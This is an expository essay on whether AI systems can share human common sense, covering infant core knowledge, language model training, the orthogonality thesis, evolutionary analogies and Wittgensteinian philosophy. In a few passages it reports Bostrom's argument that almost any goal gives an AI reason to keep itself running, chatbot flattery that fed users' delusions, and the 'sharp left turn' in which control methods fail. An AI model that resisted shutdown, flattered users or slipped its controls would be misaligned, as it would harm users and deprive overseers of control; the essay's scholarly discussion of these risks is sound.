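# Alien Minds and the Orthogonality Thesis: Can an AI Share Human Common Sense Without Human History?

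## What is human common sense, and what would it take to share it?

Common sense consists of the concepts, everyday judgements and practical concerns that members of a human community take for granted in one another. People rely on it when they leave something unsaid and expect others to understand. Most accounts trace it to a shared evolutionary past and a childhood among other people. An artificial intelligence (AI) system has neither. The best-known AI systems today are language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, most of it written by humans. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about how much human common sense a system can acquire this way.

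AI researchers took up common sense early, mainly as a problem about knowledge. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, used the phrase in the title of a 1958 paper. *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* quotes his test, which was whether a program could deduce for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what people tell it and what it already knows. Douglas Lenat, who spent decades on a database of everyday facts called Cyc, described common sense as the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume their readers have, such as the fact that an object cannot be in two places at once.

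In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) thought that this work had left out the main thing. They define common sense as the ability to make good use of ordinary knowledge from experience to reach ordinary, practical goals. People who tell a friend to use a little common sense are asking for this ability, not for answers to questions such as whether a wheelbarrow weighs more than a grizzly bear. Cyc can draw inferences, but the user supplies the goals and the situation, and the conclusions are of no use to Cyc itself. Brachman and Levesque judged that no AI system had much common sense, but they were writing before the current generation of language models. Their definition does not depend on that judgment, and it makes goals part of common sense.

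Common sense also has a social side. Marvin Minsky, another early AI researcher, observed in a book chapter, *What do we mean by Common Sense?*, that people use the term for whatever they expect others to know and find obvious. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) uses a definition from the human sciences, in which common sense is the set of beliefs that members of a community mutually uphold. This requires people to know that others share their beliefs. Two neighbours may each think it rude to telephone at three in the morning, but neither can count on the other not to call without knowing that the other thinks so too.

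### One request and its background

Suppose a host says to someone, "Clear the table before the guests come." The hearer needs the concepts to understand the request, including what tables, dishes and guests are, and that clearing a table means taking things off it, not carrying it out of the room. The hearer also needs the judgement to throw away the crumpled napkins but keep the leftover half of a cake, though the host mentioned neither. Finally, the hearer needs a motive. Someone who wants the evening to go well will wipe up the wine under the last plate and ask about the laptop at the far end, while someone who only wants to be done will stop when the dishes are gone.

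*The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) sets out an argument about language that the philosopher John Searle built on requests of this kind. A customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes takes it for granted that the waiter will not deliver it to his house, encase it in concrete or stuff it into his pockets. He says none of this, but a steak encased in concrete does not fulfil his order. Another example is the verb "cut", which Searle holds to be unambiguous. A person who stabs the lawn with a knife has not cut the grass, and a person who drives a lawnmower over a cake has not cut the cake.

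Recanati credits Searle with showing three things about these background assumptions. First, every utterance depends on an indefinite number of them. Second, what counts as obeying changes if we imagine a world where they fail. If shops sold strips of grass to people who wanted a lawn quickly, slicing grass might be the right way to cut it. Third, a speaker cannot spell out one assumption without relying on others. The host who adds "but keep the cake" now trusts the hearer not to keep it on the floor. If Searle is right, nobody can convey common sense as a complete list of instructions, and the hearer must already have most of it.

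### Sharing concepts, judgements and motives

A person can have the right concepts, judgements or motives without having all three. A visitor from a household that throws out whatever is left on the table has every concept needed to understand the request, but throws out the cake. A sulking teenager knows that the cake should stay and does nothing. A three-year-old is eager to help but puts the forks in the bin.

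Whether an AI system can share human common sense involves three questions: whether it can have our concepts, whether it judges everyday matters as we do, and whether it cares about what we care about. These questions are related, since a system with no concept of a guest can hardly judge what a guest would mind. But a system could have the concept and still judge differently from us, or judge as we do and not care whether the guest minds.

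Judging as others do involves two abilities, which Nguyen and colleagues measure separately. They ask each respondent whether a statement is right and whether most other people would agree with it. Siding with the majority raises a respondent's "consensus" score, and guessing the majority view correctly raises the "awareness" score. The geometric mean of the two scores is the respondent's "commonsensicality". Most of the 35 language models in the study scored below the median person on this measure. A hearer can likewise predict that the host will want to keep the cake and still think that keeping it is silly.

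Motives need separate treatment because of the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. If he is right, an agent could understand the host's wishes perfectly and not care about the evening at all.

### Where people get their common sense

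Some of it seems to be in place within months of birth. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, argue that the human mind starts out neither as one all-purpose learning device nor as a large collection of specialised ones. It starts, in their view, from a handful of systems:

- Objects. Infants expect an object to move as a connected whole, to follow an unbroken path and to affect other objects only by contact.
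- Agents. Infants expect agents to pursue goals by efficient means and to respond to one another, and they use the direction of a person's gaze to interpret what the person is doing.
- Number. The system is approximate. Six-month-olds can tell two large sets apart when one is twice the size of the other; adults manage with ratios between 1.15 and 1.3.
- Space. Children who have lost their bearings find them again from the geometry of the surrounding surfaces.

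Spelke and Kinzler add a possible fifth system, for picking out likely social partners. Twelve-month-olds in Boston watched an English speaker and a French speaker eat different foods, then reached more often for the English speaker's food.

Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things, because they look longer at what seems new to them. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) describes experiments in which four-month-olds saw a rod with its middle hidden behind a screen. When the two visible ends moved together, the babies took them for parts of one rod. When the rod stood still, the babies looked equally long at a whole rod and at two separate pieces after the experimenters removed the screen, showing that they had made no assumption either way.

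Spelke and Kinzler also looked for the same abilities where schooling could not explain them. Newly hatched chicks share some of the infants' expectations about objects. The Munduruku, an Amazonian people with no words for exact numbers beyond three, compare large quantities as accurately as educated French adults.

By 2024 Spelke counted six systems of core knowledge, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry, and called this knowledge "our species' most basic common ground". Her critics dispute the theory more than the findings. *How do babies come to know what babies know?* (Moore and Lewkowicz, 2024) praises her survey of the evidence but objects that calling core knowledge innate does not explain how it develops. *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate* (Margolis and Laurence, 2024) accepts innate concepts but argues that six systems are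 too few to account for them.

The systems Spelke describes work in much the same way in other animals, wherever researchers have tested them, and she suspects that they go back to ancestors we share with birds and fish. The oldest layer of human common ground is therefore not unique to humans, but it still comes from common descent, which a language model lacks.

According to Spelke and Kinzler, infants' core knowledge also lacks a special system for reasoning about foods or artefacts. So to a young baby the cake and the plate are both simply objects, and the child has to learn which is which and which one to save.

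Part of that learning depends on the body. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* reports that fear of heights, which might seem inborn, is absent when babies first face the danger. Babies who have just begun to crawl will go over the edge of a bed or off the top of a staircase unless their mothers are extremely vigilant. Wariness seems to grow as babies gain experience moving around.

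Spelke takes depth perception to be innate. She describes the psychologist Eleanor Gibson's "visual cliff", a platform between a shallow and an apparently deep surface, with a sheet of glass over both. Rats raised in the dark avoided the deep side the first time they saw light. Babies also refused to cross it, but the babies in that test could already crawl. Babies may therefore perceive an edge some time before they become wary of it.

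Children learn much of the rest from other people. In their first six years, Spelke notes, they pick up a language and many of the customs, beliefs and values around them, with very little explicit teaching. They appear to want to do things the way their group does. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* describes a pretend tea party in which children aged three and a half chose the items they liked best, then heard someone endorse different ones. They gave up their own choice more often when the speaker said that people always use the alternative than when the speaker called it a personal favourite. This held for both adult and child speakers, though even the appeal to a norm changed the children's choice only 28 per cent of the time.

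In *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms*, Oláh and Király (2019) showed 45 three-year-olds videos of two people, one who used tools in the usual way and one who used them in odd ways. Both people then built a tower, and the children were more likely to copy the person who had used tools in the usual way.

Conventions such as which side of the road people drive on, how they dress and how they greet each other could have been different (*The emergence of human prosociality*). Common sense therefore differs between communities, and it also varies a good deal within a single population. In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, Whiting and Watts (2024) analysed the answers of 2,046 people, who each judged 50 claims from a set of 4,407. People agreed most on plain factual statements about the physical world, according to *Commonsensicality*,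 a summary from the researchers' own laboratory, CSSLab. Groups of people who agreed with one another tended to be small, or to agree on only a few claims.

People disagreed more about sayings. For example, 12 of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. Race and political leaning made surprisingly little difference. But all the claims were in English and all the raters came from one online marketplace for small jobs, so the survey cannot show how much distant cultures disagree. An AI system that closely matched these raters might still misunderstand a household in another culture.

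### How developers make a language model

Developers begin with a neural network whose many adjustable numbers, its parameters, have random values. At that point it has no expectations about objects, agents or anything else. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, they run an enormous quantity of mostly human text through it, cut into words and parts of words called tokens. At each step the network gives every possible next token a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the token which actually came next would have had a higher one. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … the procedure lowers the sum

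−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

where p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is the probability that the network gives to the third token after the first two. The sum is small only if the network found each token likely in the light of what came before. After "she put the rest of the cake in the", it will usually do better to expect "fridge" than "bin". In this way some kitchen judgement passes from writers to the network, though none of them set out to teach it.

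After pretraining, a network will continue almost any text in almost any style. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, on ratings from people or other models, and on rewards for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests. In *The space of minds*, a short, informal blog post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he thinks most of the training signal still comes from imitating human text. He argues that task rewards then push a model towards working out what will earn the reward, and that companies encourage flattery by favouring the versions that keep users coming back.

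Much of what shaped people is missing from this process. Karpathy says natural selection gave animals a drive to stay alive in a dangerous physical world, innate reactions such as fear, anger and disgust, and a great deal of mental machinery for dealing with allies and rivals. An animal that fails at a vital task dies, and he thinks this pressure produces more general competence than a model's training does. A language model has never crawled towards the edge of a bed or had a childhood in which it cared whether it did things the way its group did.

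A language model does have the written record of people who went through all this. The record includes recipes, parenting advice, quarrels over manners, accident reports and novels with dinner parties in them, and many current models also train on pictures. Karpathy regards language models as a first contact with non-animal intelligence, and a confusing one, because they are still rooted in animal intelligence through the human material they train on. That material leaves out much of common sense, since people seldom write down what they expect every reader to know. Customers who order steak, for example, don't specify that it should come without concrete. A model can learn that assumption only indirectly, from what people write about meals that did or didn't go as expected.

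## Does a mind that did not evolve have to be alien?

Because of these different histories, some philosophers and AI researchers expect an AI's mind to be very unlike ours. They usually picture a space of possible minds, in which each point is one way to build a mind and similar minds lie close together. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) traces the phrase to the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, who published a paper on the structure of this space in 1984. According to *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018), the space includes the minds of every animal on Earth, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone could build.

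Bostrom describes human minds as a small and fairly tight cluster in this space. He thinks the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill can seem vastly different only because we judge by the range of people we know. If their brains lay side by side, we might not be able to tell whose was whose, and under a microscope we would find the same layers of cortex and the same types of neuron. He grants that seemingly small differences can still have large effects on how a brain works.

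The argument then runs as follows:

1. Human minds form a small cluster in the space of possible minds.
2. They do so because natural selection shaped their common ancestors, and people inherit brains of much the same design.
3. Developers make AI systems by another process.
4. That process does not steer its products towards the human cluster.
5. An AI's mind will therefore probably lie somewhere else.

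People easily mistake the results of their own ancestry for facts about the world. Bostrom quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky suggests that the artist thought the woman was attractive in herself and never asked what a giant insect would find attractive. Someone who assumes that any intelligent machine would see the point of saving the cake may be making the same mistake.

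Bostrom goes further and claims that an AI could have motives less human than a space alien's. The alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and its young. If it came from a social species, it might also resent freeloaders and worry about its reputation. An AI need not care about any of this for its own sake. Bostrom imagines one whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

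### What natural selection gave to people

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin considered how a different ancestry would affect morality. He thought it very probable that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once its intellect came close to ours. He reasoned that social instincts are always present, while desires such as hunger pass and leave no vivid memory. An animal that could remember its actions would therefore feel regret after following a passing desire against its social instincts. Language would then let the group tell its members how to behave, and habit would strengthen both their social instincts and their obedience to the group.

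Darwin thought that beings raised under different conditions could have different ideas of right and wrong. If people were raised under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin doubted it, since human societies had often dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls.

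Sidgwick assumed that greater intelligence makes morals gentler, but Darwin thought that social instincts set the direction of a creature's morals, while intelligence lets it compare and remember. On Darwin's account, a machine with a powerful intellect but no social instincts would have no reason to develop even a bee's conscience. Whether human text can give language models a substitute for those instincts is an open question.

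Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks an AI without human history can share human common sense only in part. He defines values broadly, as systematic preferences for some options over others, and traces them back to the first living cells. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, while a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. Heylighen explains the difference by autopoiesis, or self-production. An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts, which requires taking in food and getting rid of waste, and it dies if this process stops. In his view, the distinction between good and bad began with the difference between conditions that help this process and conditions that threaten it.

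An animal that dies from eating a poisonous berry cannot learn from the mistake. Successful organisms therefore evolved internal substitutes for natural selection, which the theorist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors". A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The substitute can go wrong, since some poisonous fruit is sweet, but lineages that keep making such mistakes die out. Evolution added further selectors on top of the old ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal that can imagine the pain will avoid the bush altogether. In people, feelings, beliefs and social norms work in the same way over longer periods. Heylighen stresses that these selectors never add up to a single score. They deal with different parts of a situation and often conflict.

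A language model, by contrast, produces answers for people and does not produce or maintain itself. Heylighen points out that if its data centre lost power, the model would stop running without having done anything to prevent it. Users and companies keep the systems they find useful, so usefulness plays the role for AI systems that survival plays for animals. He concludes that these systems have "acquired preferences" but lack "inherent values". They can imitate human value judgements very closely, but nothing is at stake for them.

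Karpathy draws a similar contrast between animal evolution and the "commercial evolution" of language models. He acknowledges that brains and models also differ in their materials and in how they learn, and that animals keep learning while a model starts each conversation from the same fixed parameters. But he thinks the difference in what the two processes select for matters most, because it determines where each kind of mind will end up. His list of animal drives includes curiosity, fun and play as well as harsher ones. He describes a language model as starting out as a "shape shifter" that imitates many kinds of writer.

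The fact that AI did not evolve reassures Heylighen and alarms Bostrom. Heylighen thinks the wish to dominate comes from competition for food, mates and rank, so a system without that past has no reason to want power. He worries more about flattery, since chatbots that agree with everything have encouraged some users' delusions. But on Darwin's account, and on most others, care for others also comes from natural selection, so an AI without that past may lack it too. Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any goal for the future has a reason to keep itself running, even if it places no value on its own survival. Heylighen rejects both this argument and the orthogonality thesis.

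Heylighen's own account also has a gap. He shows how values could have arisen through self-maintenance, but not that this is the only way they can arise. He even describes reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever earned a reward, as a form of vicarious selection. Training would then give a model selectors of its own, tuned to pleasing users and completing tasks. Heylighen answers that such preferences lack the persistence and force of biological values outside the model's exchanges with users. That is a claim about how models behave, so researchers have to test it on models and cannot settle it from the preferences' origin alone.

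### A small cluster need not be unlikely

The step from "human minds are a small part of the space" to "an AI will probably lie outside it" needs an assumption about how AI systems come out of that space. Write H for the region of human-like minds and T for the process that makes the AI. The conclusion requires a low value for

P(the mind lies in H | T made it).

The size of H does not give this number. A pack of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, which are equally likely only after a thorough shuffle. Packs fresh from one factory usually come in the same order because the factory arranges them that way.

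There is no way to pick a mind at random so that every possible mind is equally likely. Yampolskiy treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many of them. Each program is a finite string of symbols, so we could put all of them in one endless numbered list. Suppose we gave every program on the list the same probability. If that probability were above zero, the total would be infinite, and if it were zero, the total would be zero. Probabilities have to add up to one, so some programs must be more probable than others.

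A common choice is to favour short programs. We could, for instance, give every program of n bits the weight 4⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ such programs, so together they get 2⁻ⁿ, and the sum over all lengths (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) is one. This makes simple minds far more likely than complicated ones. Bostrom relies on simplicity in this way when he says that an AI that counts sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This may well be true if engineers write the goal by hand, since "count the grains" is short and nobody has managed to write down everything a good host cares about. But the developers of language models instead train a network to predict human writing, which is very unlike drawing at random from all possible minds.

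Defenders of the argument can accept this and still ask which of an AI's features training brings closer to the human cluster. Training is based on the network's predictions, and different inner workings could produce the same predictions. It also rewards good predictions for all kinds of writers. A network that can continue both a devoted grandmother's letter and a swindler's has learned much about what each of them wants, without having to want it too. The reply from human text is therefore a good answer to the claim that an AI's knowledge of people must be poor. It gives weaker support to the claim that an AI would share human motives, because a text shows a motive through what its writer says and does, and a network can learn to predict both.

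Picturing minds as points in a space makes it easy to overlook that we have to choose how to measure the distance between them. Bostrom compares Arendt and Hill by how their brains are built, and by that standard any language model is very far from both. If we compared minds by what they would do with half a cake, a model might be closer to the host than some of the guests are. Neither measure suits every purpose. A system can also share many of our concepts but few of our motives, which we would miss if we simply called it "alien".

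### Shared problems and shared solutions

Perhaps an AI would end up thinking like us even if no one tried to make it do so. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued that we could talk with creatures from another planet, if they wanted to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. Minsky thought these limits leave few good ways to think, and he gave two reasons.

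One is economy. A scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) combinations of them. A creature that stored each scene whole would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. It does much better if it divides the scene into objects that stay recognisable when other things change. For similar reasons, it needs some idea of causes to predict what its actions will do, and goals and subgoals to divide up its time. Minsky said he could not prove that every intelligent being must work like this, but he saw no other method of comparable power.

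His other reason, which he called the sparseness principle, came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They set out to run every possible Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a short table of rules, beginning with the smallest tables. Some of the first few thousand machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concluded that any search that starts with simple processes will soon come across arithmetic, and that anything similar but not identical to arithmetic is vastly more complicated.

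He invites readers to try altering arithmetic. If we leave out the number 4 and let 2 + 2 be 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once we have made everything consistent again, we have only renamed the old numbers. If we treat 139 and 145 as the same number, 6 becomes zero and 4 + 5 becomes 3, so the system is useless for counting things such as sheep.

If Minsky is right, developers don't have to aim at the human cluster for an AI to share some of our concepts. The concepts he proposes also resemble the core knowledge that Spelke finds in infants, which includes systems for objects, agents and number. Evolution may have built these systems into us and other animals because they are useful in the physical world. If so, a learner with a different past could arrive at them too. Researchers have since measured whether separately trained AI systems become similar.

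Minsky called his own arguments "very weak". They may hold only for the early stages of a mind's development, while it is still concerned with survival, communication and control of its surroundings. He wrote that sparseness must also fail at some point, because complicated things have many workable variants. Table manners are surely an example, since there is more than one good way to treat a guest. He also warned that we are bad at telling which of our ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy because a great deal of brain machinery handles it without our noticing, and some aliens might find it astonishing. Much of common sense could likewise seem obvious to us only because we inherited the machinery for it.

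There are also technical reasons to doubt Minsky's argument. A few thousand tiny machines are a small sample for conclusions about minds, and developers do not train neural networks by trying out programs in order of length. But even if his case for objects, causes and numbers succeeds, it does not extend to motives. Minsky expects every intelligent being to have the concept of a goal, which leaves open what its goals are. Bostrom's sand-counter would need arithmetic, planning and a concept of objects, and if simplicity makes arithmetic likely, it may also make the goal of counting sand likely.

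### Is training more like evolution or more like growing up?

Writers who fear that training will produce alien motives often point to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more copies of an animal's genes in later generations, a quantity that biologists call inclusive fitness. People do not want to maximise that quantity, and most people who ever lived had never heard of genes. They want sex, food, friends and respect, which used to lead to descendants, but contraception now lets them have sex without having children. By analogy, developers could train an AI for one thing and get a system that wants another, and the difference might show only when the system's circumstances change.

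Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes this comparison. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase and the methods that had kept it under control stop working. The essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, according to *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Pope objects that natural selection works on two levels at once, in a way that AI training does not. Selection changes genes a little with each generation, while every animal's brain learns throughout its life, and almost all of this learning is lost when the animal dies.

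Pope roughly estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of natural selection. Culture let people pass on some of this learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He thinks this explains the sudden rise of human abilities, and he expects no similar jump in AI because developers already use most of their computing power to train one large network directly.

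Pope uses the same structure to explain why people do not value inclusive fitness. Selection could not correct what a brain was learning, and the brain's own learning signals did not include inclusive fitness. He also argues that each person learns afresh in the world they are born into, rather than being trained in the Stone Age and then released into modern life. On this view, someone who uses contraception today is a newly trained system with different experiences, so the example does not show a trained system going wrong in a new environment.

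Pope considers learning within a lifetime a better guide to AI training than evolution, though he adds that this is a very low bar. He also thinks current models get their values mainly from their training data, and much less from details of their design. This makes human text look like a promising source of human values, because people pick up many of their values from those around them, and a model learns from what such people wrote.

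Yet a child also brings something to its upbringing. Pope counts the brain's reward circuits among the things that direct its learning, and natural selection built those circuits. A puppy raised in the same house as a child hears the same scoldings about the cake but never acquires a concept of hospitality. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a written exchange about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether evolution prepares children to take praise and punishment as moral lessons, so that a system without this preparation would learn only to comply on the surface. Yudkowsky answers that this is one of several things that would go wrong, and that matching ordinary children even in three of these respects would not be enough.

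Pope and Yudkowsky agree that people learn much of what they value, but disagree about how much the inherited part contributes. Pope can reply that developers have an advantage over evolution because they choose the data and rewards, observe the results and correct them. Yudkowsky doubts that any choice of data and rewards will produce human values without the inherited mechanisms that let children learn them. The experiments with infants and young children in the previous section favour Yudkowsky to some extent, because they show that children start with expectations about objects and people, then copy those who follow local customs. They do not show that this is the only way to acquire human values.

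Other critics think the evolutionary analogy gets the history wrong. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* disputes the account in which evolution made people care about sex, which reliably led to children until contraception broke the link. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that evolution succeeded by its own standard, because intelligence hugely increased the human population. The essay adds that if intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of their cities, and we find none. That is thin evidence, since Earth has produced only one species that builds cities. A large population also shows only that human motives have served reproduction well so far, not that people came to share evolution's "goal". Developers who want an AI to care about people would want more than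 useful results so far.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between invented characters, one character raises a simpler objection to comparing training with evolution: engineers constantly train networks for very specific tasks and get systems that perform them. This is true, and it counts against anyone who thinks that training cannot shape its product. But a system can perform a task without wanting what its trainer wants. Similarly, people who used to have many children did what evolution had selected for very well, without necessarily wanting to spread their genes.

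Alexander later proposed a way to sort out these comparisons in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, which describes brains and language models as products of nested loops of optimisation. For people the outermost loop is evolution, and for models it is the companies that design them. Neither evolution nor the companies can build in everything a mind will need to know, so both supply a way of learning. For the brain, Alexander relies on the theory of predictive coding, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. A language model learns in much the same way by predicting the next token.

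Both human brains and language models learn a model of the world, because knowing about tigers is the best way to predict what happens when one appears. Neither has to think about the process that shaped it. A student working on a sum is not thinking about reproduction, although evolution shaped the student's brain, and a monk can use the same kind of brain to choose celibacy. Similarly, a language model does not have to solve the sum by thinking about which words tend to follow others. Alexander cites research by the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents its position in the line on a twisted curve in six dimensions, which looks very strange, but he notes that brain cells that track location also seem to use strange shapes in many dimensions. Strange low-level mechanisms therefore do not prove that a mind is alien at higher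 levels.

Alexander's comparison is a good answer to people who say that a system trained to predict text cannot think. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom, because it leaves the outermost loops different. The human one selected for survival and children, which gave people their hunger, their fear and their wish to belong, while the AI one selects for profit. The inner loops also differ slightly, because a child who meets a tiger has to predict the pain of the bite, while a language model has to predict what people write about it.

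## Does common sense depend on having a body and living among people?

Some philosophers think people share common sense because they share a way of life: they have similar bodies, need food, rest and company, and grow up taking part in the same activities. On this view, a machine that had never lived like this would lack common sense even if it had an exact copy of a human brain, a case to which the argument from evolution would not apply. Within AI, the argument from a shared way of life was first used to explain why early programs could not tell what mattered in an ordinary situation.

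### How a system knows what matters

The frame problem began as a technical difficulty for researchers who wrote a program's knowledge as logical statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house that is painted blue and then moved to the garden. A program with one rule for the effect of painting and another for the effect of moving can conclude that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. Programmers can add a statement that moving an object doesn't change its colour, but with M actions and N properties they will need almost M × N such statements, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

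Researchers instead wanted a single general rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion there, and a conclusion drawn from the rule has to be withdrawn when someone moves the object into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel a conclusion, and they have more or less solved the technical problem.

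Daniel Dennett, Jerry Fodor and other philosophers saw a wider problem behind it. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. It has to update its record of where the cup and any spoon in it are, but it can ignore the date and the temperature of the room. A robot with as much knowledge as a person could hardly check every fact each time it moved its arm. It should check only the relevant ones, but those depend on what it is doing. It matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the frame problem in this wide sense as the difficulty of explaining, without magic, how a system manages to respond to what is relevant in its context.

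Faster computers do not remove the difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has typed in the two words. A system with common sense would have to work out for itself that bananas and mandolins are relevant to its task. A robot could stop thinking after a while and overlook some things, as people do, but Fodor replied that we still need to know how people stop in roughly the right place.

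### Dreyfus on needs and bodies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that adding more facts would never solve this problem. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, uses the example of a knife, which may be there for eating, for surgery or for a fight. A program can interpret the knife once it knows that it is dealing with a dinner. But it has to recognise the dinner from features such as plates and knives, and it needs a wider context to know which features count. His argument can be set out in five steps:

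1. What a fact means for action depends on the context.
2. A program that applies rules to separate facts can recognise a context only by applying more rules to more facts, which need a wider context in turn.
3. This regress would end if some facts always meant the same thing, as a red spot always signals mating time to a stickleback. Adult human life has no such facts.
4. People avoid the regress because they are always in a situation already, and their purposes make some things in it stand out. These purposes come from bodily needs, which their culture has shaped.
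5. Nobody can write this background down in full, because any fact might become important and because human needs themselves change.

A hungry guest notices the cake without searching a list of facts about the room. Dreyfus reported with approval that robot builders at the Stanford Research Institute had found it cheaper to let a robot look at a real room than to store a detailed model of one. He thought people do the same, since their best model of the world is the world itself.

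Dreyfus thought artificial common sense might be possible, since he saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build an embodied agent from parts sufficiently like ours. He objected to attempts to program a digital computer with a fully formed adult intelligence. He left open whether a computer could start like a child and learn, but he doubted it because he suspected that learning already requires a sense of the situation, which computers lacked. The possibility of learning became important when researchers returned to neural networks, which learn from examples.

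In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart welcomed that return with reservations. They suggested that common sense might be a skill, so that a child who plays with liquids and solids for years learns how to handle them without forming a theory about them. A neural network could perhaps acquire such a skill too, but it would have to extend what it learned to new cases of the same type, and the brothers asked what makes a case the same type. The "continue this sequence" questions in intelligence tests, for example, all have more than one possible answer, and we mark one as correct because most people share a sense of what is simple and reasonable.

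A designer can build a network that finds only reasonable answers, but the common sense is then the designer's and will not adapt to other contexts. The brothers concluded that a network could learn from its own experience to generalise like people only if it shared our needs, desires and emotions and had a humanlike body that could move and get hurt. They were now making a claim about machines that learn, so the success of language models is direct evidence for or against it.

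### Forms of life and the talking lion

Dreyfus took part of his argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) connects language with what people do together. Wittgenstein writes that to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life. He thinks giving orders, asking questions and chatting are as much a part of our natural history as walking, eating and playing. Hacker, a leading commentator on Wittgenstein, points out that "form of life" occurs only three times in the book, so readers have to work out its meaning largely from the examples around it.

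In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a person points at two nuts and says, "That is called 'two'." The definition is exact, but a hearer might take "two" as a name for this group of nuts. Similarly, "This is the king" explains a chess piece only to someone who already knows what a piece in a game is. An explanation of a word works if the learner can already do something with it, and Wittgenstein thinks people get this ability through training and by joining in with other people.

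Law (2026) quotes Wittgenstein's remark from later in the book, in Elizabeth Anscombe's translation: "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." On the usual reading, the lion's words would belong to activities and concerns that we do not share. A lion has an evolved brain, a body, hunger and pain, so if Wittgenstein is right, these are not enough for mutual understanding.

Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion probably exaggerates. People who spend years watching lions learn to tell a threat from an invitation to play, and a talking lion would presumably mention things we also know, such as meat. The remark also fits language models badly, because a lion would need words for a life of its own, whereas a model has learned its words from records of human orders, jokes and prayers. A model is more like someone who has read every chess book but never played.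 That person knows what a chess piece is and might play well.

### McDowell on going on in the same way

Another of Wittgenstein's examples is a pupil who learns to add 2. He writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, and insists that he is doing the same as before. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) uses the example to attack what he calls a consoling myth, the idea that an inner mechanism keeps people following a rule correctly. The pupil's answers up to 1000 fitted both our understanding of "add 2" and his. However long we test people, we can check only finitely many of the infinitely many cases the rule covers.

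McDowell thinks we are right to trust that our friends won't suddenly write 1004, but that we misunderstand why. He follows the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who thought that people carry words into new contexts in the same way because they share interests, feelings, a sense of humour, and a sense of what is outrageous or what resembles what. Cavell called all this "the whirl of organism". McDowell thinks even arithmetic depends on it, although people agree about arithmetic so completely that we don't notice.

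The dependence is easier to see in moral life. McDowell argues that if someone turned kindness into a set of rules, however subtle, applying them mechanically would in some cases strike the person who wrote them as wrong. A rule to spare people's feelings, for instance, fails when sparing one person's feelings would violate another person's rights. Yet children learn to be kind from a few examples and some talk about them, and then handle new cases. On McDowell's account, the examples adjust a sensitivity to similarities that children already have, thanks to "common human nature and shared forms of life", and children do not guess a hidden formula.

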